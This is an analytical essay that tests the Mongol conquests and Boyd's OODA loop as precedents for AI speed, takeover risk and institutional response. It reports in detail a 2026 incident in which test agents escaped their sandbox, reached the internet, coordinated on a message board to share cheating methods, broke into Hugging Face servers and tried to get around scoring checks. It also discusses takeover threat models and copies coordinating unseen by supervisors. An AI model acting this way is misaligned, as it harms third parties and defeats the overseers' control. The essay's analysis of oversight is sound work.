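Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote his doctorate on Boyd, concedes that Boyd "cherry-picked" history to support patterns he had first seen in air combat. But he thinks most critics attack a simplified OODA loop that Boyd never drew. In an earlier book, *Science, Strategy and War*, Osinga argued that the usual reading, in which the faster side wins, is incomplete. In his view, Boyd's real subject was adaptation, meaning how a group keeps its picture of the world up to date and stops its enemy from doing so. Boyd also discussed how to defeat each kind of warfare he described, including the kinds he preferred.

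Osinga's reading of Boyd is convincing. Boyd's slides list variety, harmony and initiative alongside rapidity, and Hammond says that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down. But this reading doesn't strengthen Boyd's evidence on the Mongols.

It also makes the theory harder to test. If "getting inside the loop" can mean moving faster, moving less predictably or understanding more, almost any victory will fit. Osinga himself lists the complaint that Boyd never tested the loop as a hypothesis. Another critic he cites, Major J. P. Storr, denies that armies have OODA loops at all, since they make many decisions at once at different levels. Each of the sultan's garrisons, for example, had its own commander, news and choices, so it isn't clear whose loop the Mongols were supposed to be inside.

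A fair test of Boyd's explanation would measure each side's cycle without looking at who won. A historian would need to know when commanders learned of a change, when they decided what to do and when their troops acted. The Hungarian dates nearly provide this for Béla, but nobody has similar dates for Batu. For most Mongol campaigns, then, the explanation is possible but unproved.

Reviewers disagree about Robinson's book. *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist*, in The Strategy Bridge, calls it important and welcomes it as a change from earlier, "effusive" books. Ian Brown, a Marine officer and the editor of the Quantico transcripts, titled his review *Opportunity Lost*. In the preface to the transcripts, he complains that writers keep attributing ideas to Boyd on thin evidence. The complaint is fair, but the full transcript also makes Boyd's historical mistakes easier to see.

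### From the briefing to automated command

The US Marine Corps adopted Boyd's ideas in its manual *Warfighting*, published in 1989 and revised in 1997. The manual describes maneuver warfare as an attempt to shatter the enemy's cohesion through rapid, focused and unexpected actions, and it treats speed as relative to the enemy's. In *Opportunity Lost*, Brown describes Boyd's influence on this doctrine as deep. Marines can find the advice useful without accepting Boyd's account of Khwarazm, since the doctrine also draws on other wars and on their own experience.

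Other parts of the US military took a narrower lesson from Boyd. Brown and Osinga cite *Joint Vision 2010*, a 1990s plan that promised "OODA-loop dominance", with American forces completing all four steps much faster than their opponents. Price (2023) connects Boyd with joint all-domain command and control, a program to link the sensors and weapons of all the US services. Its planners want software to sort the data and help commanders act sooner. But in the passage Price quotes, Boyd wanted to trap the enemy in "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos". A faster network helps with that only if commanders use it to do something the enemy doesn't understand.

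Several military writers doubt that speed is the right goal. In *Shaping and Adapting*, a Marine Corps University paper, Tremblay says that people have oversimplified Boyd and warns against "acting for the sake of acting". *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, published by the Marine Corps Association, argues that strategy depends less on fast decisions than on understanding the right problem. It proposes a different cycle for strategists: discovery, design, decision, and then dissemination and monitoring.

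Their doubts fit Boyd's emphasis on orientation. Software that delivers reports sooner can reduce the delay in the two-town example, but it can't correct a commander who misunderstands them. Getting the news a month earlier would not have helped the French chronicler who took Chinggis Khan for a "King David".

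## How fast AI systems act and how fast institutions respond

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI noticed about a week later, and California sued four months after that. Much of the delay came from people missing or misjudging signals, which faster institutions alone would not have fixed.

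### Quick steps, many copies and shared results

Individual steps are getting only moderately faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports output speeds up to 30% higher than version 5.1's. An optional fast mode, at twice the price, generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. If both gains apply in full, the new model in fast mode is 3.25 times as fast as the old one.

Running many copies at once can save more time. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second attempt with far more agents. The output is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

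| | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Dozens of agents and a researcher | 1,000 agents |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Output per hour | 23 million tokens | 70 million tokens |

The second team was about nine times as fast because it wrote three times as much per hour and needed only a third as much text. The extra agents can explain the higher output, but the shorter text probably owed more to a newer model and the 47 results Anthropic supplied from the first proof. Even if "dozens" meant fifty, the second team had twenty times as many agents but wrote only three times as much per hour.

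Large teams of agents also run into practical limits. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shared resources such as a budget. Groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody, and some teams stalled as they grew.

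The agents in a team can also share results almost immediately. Anthropic's first attempts at the Fermat proof failed because agents lost track of what the others had done. The thousand agents used a common database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

Agents can pass on ways to cheat just as quickly, and they did so during the Hugging Face break-in.

### The Hugging Face break-in

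OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, without open internet access. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and these agents looked for ways to cheat.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, with times in UTC. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

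| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and decide not to stop the run |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get around the new controls, reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
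| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Another alert reaches OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible |
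| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The outside investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message. By 13 July the agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, many of which shared ways to cheat. According to OpenAI, one agent made a Hugging Face server reveal confidential information, and agents in separate tests then repeated the technique.

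### Why nobody stopped it sooner

OpenAI had warning signs more than six weeks before the agents ran a command at Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. A month later, staff investigated the 27 June alert and correctly linked it to the test, but did not see how serious it was. After the server failed in July, the people in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring then failed to alert the researchers running the test.

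The attack itself was not especially fast step by step. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July:

17,600 actions ÷ 108 hours = 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds

A person could type commands at that rate for a while, but not for four and a half days. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. "Hours" fits the stage that took under 13 hours, but the whole campaign took days.

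The volume of activity was a bigger problem for human supervisors. Reading the 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person 583 hours, or nearly fifteen working weeks. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Rapid sharing also spread a mistaken belief among the agents. Within hours they had worked out a general way to produce the answers the test required. But they believed the scoring system would also check how they had produced the answers, so they spent days looking for ways around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

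Defenders can use AI as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with helping to detect the attack and says AI agents analyzed the logs in hours instead of the usual days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked this work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face used a model it could run on its own computers. The attackers had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

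OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and during that time agents gained more access to OpenAI's own systems. Automatic checks could have acted sooner. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. In Anthropic's Fermat experiment, software checked every command before it ran.

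### Reporting deadlines, investigations and laws

Three laws set deadlines for companies to report serious AI incidents:

| Law | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
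| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

OpenAI made a public disclosure the day after it connected its agents with the break-in. Of the deadlines above, only SB 53's 24-hour rule for emergencies would have required it to act as quickly. But a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't speed up discovery. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came 46 hours after the agents' first command on its servers, so even a 72-hour deadline counted from that first command would have expired after the attack was over.

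SB 53 may not have covered the incident. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It isn't obvious that the July break-in meets that test.

Investigating an incident takes longer than issuing the first report. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and published ten days later. Hugging Face had at first thought the agents were trying to steal answers, but the investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. A full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to METR's proposal, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

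State governments acted over a similar period. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company's disclosure. The state calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. The filing only starts the case, so any court order will come later.

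New laws are slower again:

| Law | Introduced | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months |

The European Commission proposed its AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models. Many of the Act's duties start well after it entered into force. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by more than a year.

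### The flash crash of 2010

Stock exchanges have dealt with the speed of automated trading by deciding in advance when to halt it. On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The joint report by the US securities and futures regulators traces the fall to a large investor's selling in an already nervous market. At 2:32 pm the investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that set the pace of selling by trading volume and ignored the price.

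High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

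An automatic rule at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. People could not have deliberated in that time, but they had chosen the rule beforehand.

The pause did not protect individual shares, which traded on other exchanges. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later canceled them. Regulators approved automatic pauses for the largest companies' shares five weeks after the crash. They published their full explanation of the crash almost five months after it happened, and a more permanent system of price limits began in 2013.

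The halt worked because a falling price was easy to measure and the exchange could stop every trade in that contract. Such a rule is harder to write for AI agents, because they can do harm without changing any single measurement and may work through several companies' computers. A developer can stop its own agents, as OpenAI eventually did, but it also has to deal with whatever they have left elsewhere.

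### Which steps are still slow

The Fermat proof and the break-in both took place inside computers, where agents could try something and see the result almost at once. Many other tasks include a step that more agents can't shorten. The overall gain is:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the original time that can't be shortened, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of them waiting for a laboratory experiment. If AI does the other 80 days of work 50 times as fast, the project takes 21.6 days, a speedup of 4.6. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of waiting, so the speedup could never exceed 5.

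Getting chips is among the slowest steps for AI companies. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Getting electricity can take longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from its grid connection request to completion.

Large training runs are themselves experiments, and they take three to four months according to outside estimates cited by the forum user gw in *gw's Shortform* (2026). Robots and laboratory equipment can only move so fast, and cells grow no faster when an AI designs the experiment. Human approval also takes time, though a company can remove that delay by no longer requiring approval. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that some institutions may become agent-only where agents are faster or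 cheaper than people.

### How fast the models are improving

Institutions also have to keep up with new models. OpenAI has published data on how well thirteen of its models, before the later stages of training, predicted a fixed set of the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity used to fall about 2% a year and now falls about 14% a year.

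This might mean that AI is already speeding up AI research, but gw suggests a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, so it may have fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Thirteen models from one company are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The measure also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. METR examined the pace of research inside Anthropic more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

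### Attempts to slow the pace

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement points out that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes two steps that Anthropic took on its own on 30 November. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve the next. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make this wait 60 to 90 days.

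The training delay probably gains very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is at most about 7% of the six weeks, presumably because other research continues. Lifland (2026) argues in the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

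The waiting period might do more because it applies to every new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. Researchers lose little during the wait because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait badly inadequate. Even 126 days is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing could provide.

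### Forecasts and their skeptics

Forecasts of AI progress are hard to compare, partly because they cover different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects some of the shortest timelines. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In November the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

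Mowshowitz acknowledges that many people remain skeptical. If gw is right about OpenAI's data, part of this year's jump was a one-time gain, and progress may slow again.

If the skeptics are right, governments may have time to legislate as slowly as the EU did with its AI Act and still correct their mistakes. But if AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, even a law passed as quickly as SB 53 could take effect too late.

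## Whether the Mongol case supports the argument about AI

Several writers on AI risk argue from conquest or speed, but none examines the Mongol campaigns in detail. James Miller comes closest, with one sentence in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* saying that the "speed and flexibility" of Genghis Khan's army broke older states before they could organize their defense. Miller gives no evidence for this claim, and it is at best half true of Khwarazm, where the sultan had garrisoned his towns before the Mongols arrived.

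### Arguments from conquest and from speed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, uses historical conquests to argue about AI takeover, but speed plays little part in his argument. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, published by AI Impacts, he looks at the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and at Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world even if the force is divided, knows little about its target and has only slightly better technology and cunning. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says he was arguing against a "simplistic model" of how a military takeover would work. He had read several histories by then and had not changed his overall opinion.

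Andrew Critch instead argues from speed in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. Critch showed people a slow-motion film in which a crowd hardly seems to move, then asked them to imagine AI that decides and acts 10 million times faster than humans. The ratio seems to come from dividing a processor's billion cycles per second by the hundred or so times a neuron fires per second. Critch had tried the argument on about 30 people, half of whom saw the film. Those who saw it spent longer thinking of ways things could go wrong, which suggests that the film is persuasive but doesn't show that the ratio is right.

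Other writers are more concerned with how fast AI could improve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "fast takeoff" for a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Katja Grace summarizes his reasoning in *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading group on his book:

growth in intelligence = effort spent on improving the AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

Bostrom thinks AI will at some point do most of this work itself. From then on, each improvement also increases the effort available for the next.

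In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a slower change. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people think and institutions act at their usual pace. They compare this to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

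Together these ideas suggest an argument with four premises:

1. A side with a much shorter decision cycle can finish a decisive series of actions before the other side responds.
2. AI systems will have a much shorter decision cycle than human institutions.
3. Slower physical or human steps will not hold up the decisive actions.
4. Institutions cannot shorten their response in advance.

If all four are true, an AI system, or whoever controls one, could win before anyone stopped it, but the argument doesn't show that an AI system would try to.

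### Can the faster side finish first?

The Battle of the Kalka is good evidence that a shorter decision cycle can win a battle. But the Mongols then went home, and the princes had fourteen years before the next invasion. In Hungary, Béla still raised an army after the Mongol vanguard had reached Pest, because the riders were too few to stop him.

Whole conquests took much longer. The Mongols invaded northern China in 1211 and finished conquering the south in 1279, 68 years later. The Song government had time to make thousands of decisions and still lost, so slow decision-making is a poor explanation for its defeat.

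A supporter of the argument could reply that AI would shorten the whole process, but that would require everything in a conquest to speed up, including the marches and sieges that took most of the Mongols' time. If everything did, 68 years would become just under seven at ten times the speed, and about eight months at a hundred times.

### How much faster would AI be?

Mongol armies covered about 1.2 to 2.1 times as much ground in a day as ordinary infantry. Writers on AI usually have far larger ratios in mind. The table shows how much the faster side could fit into the 26 days that Béla needed to assemble his army:

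| Speed ratio | What it compares | Equivalent of 26 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mongol army and infantry on the march | 52 days |
| 10 | Technological progress in MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade and in an ordinary one | 260 days |
| 100 | AI and human thinking, in a cautious estimate by one of Critch's readers | 7 years |
| 10 million | Processor cycles and the firing of neurons | 712,000 years |

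If either of the last two ratios is right, the Mongols' speed advantage was far too small to show what would happen, because no medieval ruler faced an enemy that could do seven years' work in a month.

But processor cycles are a bad measure of thinking speed, because a language model needs billions of small calculations to produce a single word. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in worked at a pace a person could match for a while. They gained more from their numbers, from sharing what they found and from never stopping. Mongol armies also gained more from endurance than from pace, so on this evidence current AI agents resemble them much more than they resemble the AI Critch asks people to imagine.

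That could change if AI improves itself quickly. Grace doubts Bostrom's argument for this, using Google as an example. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save only 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would arrive hardly any sooner. A product can speed up its own improvement substantially only if it does a large part of the company's work.

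Grace wrote this before language models could program well. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the feedback may already have begun, because AI agents now play a crucial role in building AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI contributes as much to research as people do, its contribution could grow 25-fold a year, while that of human researchers grows about 4% a year. In their simplest model, making a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold in that time, or roughly double every year.

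These figures measure the amount of research, not the length of a decision cycle. A government might face ten times as many new problems in a year without any single opponent acting ten times as fast. We can't predict from thirteenth-century history whether governments will face only more problems or also faster opponents.

AI systems also can't use their speed if they have to wait for a person to approve each step. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that competition may force companies to give up such approvals, because rivals without them would be more efficient. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026) predicts that any armed force that insists on keeping people in the loop will lose. This prediction assumes that the faster decision is usually good enough, but at Pest, Archbishop Ugrin decided faster than King Béla and led his men into a marsh.

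### What would slow the decisive steps?

The Mongols could decide quickly, but their ponies still walked about 16 miles a day. They waited nine months to cross the Danube, and the siege of Xiangyang took five years. Deciding faster would have made little difference in these cases.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a similar point about research. However clever an AI is, it has to test its ideas, and intelligence doesn't make a physical test run faster. Luuk simulated an agent that searches for useful discoveries among many useless ones. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick the best available test instead of a random one, but each test takes just as long. In the simulation of digital research, a perfect agent finished in 9.4 units of time. It needed 902 when each test took a hundred times as long,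 as a physical experiment might.

Luuk also works out how much faster the more intelligent of two agents finds its next useful discovery:

advantage = (H + (1 − H) × r) ÷ (L + (1 − L) × r)

H is the chance that the more intelligent agent picks the best test, L is the same chance for the less intelligent agent, and r is the share of tests that would be useful. If H is 0.9, L is 0.1 and r is 0.1, the advantage is 4.8. The advantage grows as useful tests become rarer, but it never exceeds H ÷ L, which is 9 here.

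That limit follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, so it isn't a discovery about real AI. The formula compares two agents that each run one test at a time, and a thousand copies running different tests would do better. The argument about physical delays is stronger, since copies can't shorten an experiment that has to wait for the result of an earlier one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments will slow some fields, and they raise their estimate of the research effort needed tenfold to allow for this. They argue that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials took as long as before. In slower fields, AI could reuse old data, run simulations and plan each experiment very carefully.

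This is a reasonable answer if the question is how much technology changes in a decade. It works less well for a conquest, because an attacker has to complete every necessary step, and the slowest one determines how soon the conquest can finish. Hülegü's horsemen could have reached the Assassins' castles sooner without the siege train, but they needed it to capture the castles. Rendall and colleagues cite similar doubts about AI: new weapons still have to go through procurement and production, and rivals may find countermeasures or steal the technology.

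Critch's readers raised the same problem on a smaller scale. One pointed out that the energy needed to move something rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that moved 100 times as fast would need at least 10,000 times the energy. Another replied that an AI could get around slow physical steps by talking to thousands of people at once, founding companies and hiring staff.

The Mongols did something like this when they used Chinese engineers against castles in Iran, and Cortés relied heavily on local allies against the Aztecs. Conquerors have often overcome obstacles by using other people's skills. Luuk answers that persuading one person should not be enough when several people must separately approve an important action. That is true of a well-designed system, but Bukhara's citizens opened the city gates while the citadel was still holding out.

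Luuk makes an exception for attacks that take place entirely inside computers, such as moving money or changing the settings of a cloud service. Tests are quick in these attacks, and the attacker may never need to wait for anything physical. The third premise is most plausible in these cases, and the Mongol example is least informative about them, because the Mongols could do nothing decisive without moving men and horses.

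### Can institutions prepare?

Bostrom's argument depends on speed partly because of its effect on institutions. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which argues against a fast takeoff, explains that if takeoff took only days or hours, existing institutions would have effectively no time to check the AI. But the fourth premise is false as stated, because a measure already in place doesn't need time for deliberation. The Mamluks had their beacons and forts ready before an attack came, and the trading pause that helped stop the crash of 2010 was automatic.

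A weaker version of the argument, that institutions will not prepare well enough, is harder to dismiss. The Mamluks fought the Mongols repeatedly between 1260 and 1303, and the Hungarians had 44 years between the two invasions, so both could learn from one attack before the next. If the first serious attack by AI succeeds, institutions may not get that chance. Smaller incidents can still provide some practice. For example, the July break-in led Hugging Face to change its alerts.

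It is also hard to prepare for an opponent nobody understands. Claire Zabel, in *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, notes that the Aztec emperor Moctezuma didn't know who the Spaniards were, how many more would come or how their weapons worked. Zabel finds it very hard to say what he should have done, even with centuries of hindsight, and faster messengers would not have made his choice any clearer.

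Luuk argues that compulsory approvals would slow the most intelligent AI systems most, because they waste so little time on anything else. In the digital simulation, a highly intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible steps also needed slow authorization, its advantage fell to 2.8. But a smaller ratio doesn't mean that the delay is longer. If the two agents took 10 and 86 days, an extra 32 days for each would have the same effect:

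(86 + 32) ÷ (10 + 32) = 2.8

The more intelligent agent would still finish 76 days before the other. Approvals help only if the people responsible use those 32 days to notice the attack and stop it.

They also have to be in place early. Luuk notes that nobody could limit a system's intelligence during a fast takeoff, because the system would improve faster than its operators could act. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start now on some slow tasks, such as negotiating agreements to share power and creating new legal institutions. They expect AI advisers to help with other decisions later, but people will still need time to read and discuss the advice.

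White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, warns that automated military decisions could make forces easier to deceive and let a crisis get out of control, and wants commanders to set limits before fighting begins. The Mamluks accepted a milder version of this risk when they mobilized at the slightest hint of a raid. False alarms wasted their money and tired their horses, but one in an automated missile system could start a war.

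### Comparing the parts

The next table compares the parts of the Mongol system, and the defenses against it, with their nearest equivalents in AI:

| Thirteenth century | AI | What they share | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remounts | Copies of a model | They add more endurance than top speed | A man rides one pony at a time, but copies all work at once |
| Grass | Chips and electricity | Shortage limits how many can work in one place | Riders could seize pasture by arriving; data centers need staff and a power grid |
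| The yam | Messages between agents | Distant parts share news, and heavy use overloads the system | A letter from the Volga took weeks; agents share results almost at once |
| Columns with a plan agreed beforehand | Copies that act alike without messages | Neither needs orders during the attack | Columns needed a council and spare days; copies have the same training |
| Mamluk beacons and forts | Automatic halts and authority delegated beforehand | Defenders make the main decision before the attack | Anyone could recognize an army crossing the Euphrates; harmful AI activity can look ordinary |

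Coordination without messages could be a greater problem with AI than it was with the Mongols. Two copies of a model that receive the same information may well make the same choice, so a supervisor who reads their messages might find no sign of a plan. But the copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. Sübe'etei reportedly refused to retreat at Muhi when Batu wanted to, whereas a second copy of Batu might have agreed to retreat. Copies are also easier to stop than horsemen. Four days after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI stopped all use of the model mainly responsible, but nobody had a comparable way to stop every Mongol horseman in Hungary.

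OpenAI could do this because it controlled access to the model. Apart from the size of the speed ratio, the largest difference from the Mongols is that AI systems run on infrastructure that people own. The owner of a data center supplies everything an AI system needs and can cut it off, whereas the sultan of Khwarazm did not supply Chinggis with pasture or horses.

This protects people only if the owner notices the danger and is willing to act. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its tests. A company that earns money from a system, or a government that relies on it for defense, may hesitate much longer. An AI could also spread to machines whose owners don't know it is there, as the July agents briefly did at Hugging Face.

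A takeover from inside may therefore be a better comparison than an invasion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses as a comparison the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew the elected government and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The Chilean state paid for and depended on its army, much as a company or government may come to depend on AI. The paper acknowledges that, unlike in an AI takeover, people carried out the whole coup. But the coup was quick because the soldiers were already armed and in the country, an advantage the Mongols seldom had.

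### Selection bias and other causes of conquest

Famous conquests are a biased sample, because people remember the attackers who won. Suppose forty fast armies attack stronger states and four succeed. A book about great conquerors will describe the four, and its readers may conclude that fast armies usually win, although nine in ten failed. To learn whether speed helped, they would also need the success rate of slower armies.

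*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) looks for reference classes, groups of comparable cases from which to start a forecast, while accepting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. A fair reference class for the argument from speed would have to include the Mongols' defeats at Parwan and ʿAyn Jalut, their failures in Vietnam, and fast armies that are now forgotten.

Kokotajlo answers the charge that he cherry-picked his cases by noting that his three conquerors came from the same small region at about the same time. He also thinks the conquistadors had few failures relative to their successes. Critics of his post objected that European diseases contributed heavily to the conquests in the Americas. He replied that disease did not help Afonso in the Indian Ocean. Afonso's case shows that disease wasn't always necessary, but it may still have decided the outcome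 in Mexico and Peru.

The Mongols are not a good example of the small force Kokotajlo describes either. Their army of 1211 included every able-bodied man, and they may have outnumbered their opponents in many battles. They also had skilled engineers, obedient commanders and enemies who distrusted one another. His broader point, that an attacker doesn't need more power than everyone else combined, fits them better than the argument from speed does.

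The best test of how much speed mattered is to compare the Mongols with other steppe peoples. The Naimans, the Kereyit and the Kipchaks also lived on horseback and could presumably ride about as fast, but none of them built a comparable empire, and the Mongols defeated them all. Chinggis's advantage must have come mostly from something other than speed, probably from how he organized and commanded his men. If so, the closest parallel in AI is the thousand agents that divided up the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among themselves, rather than a model that writes faster.
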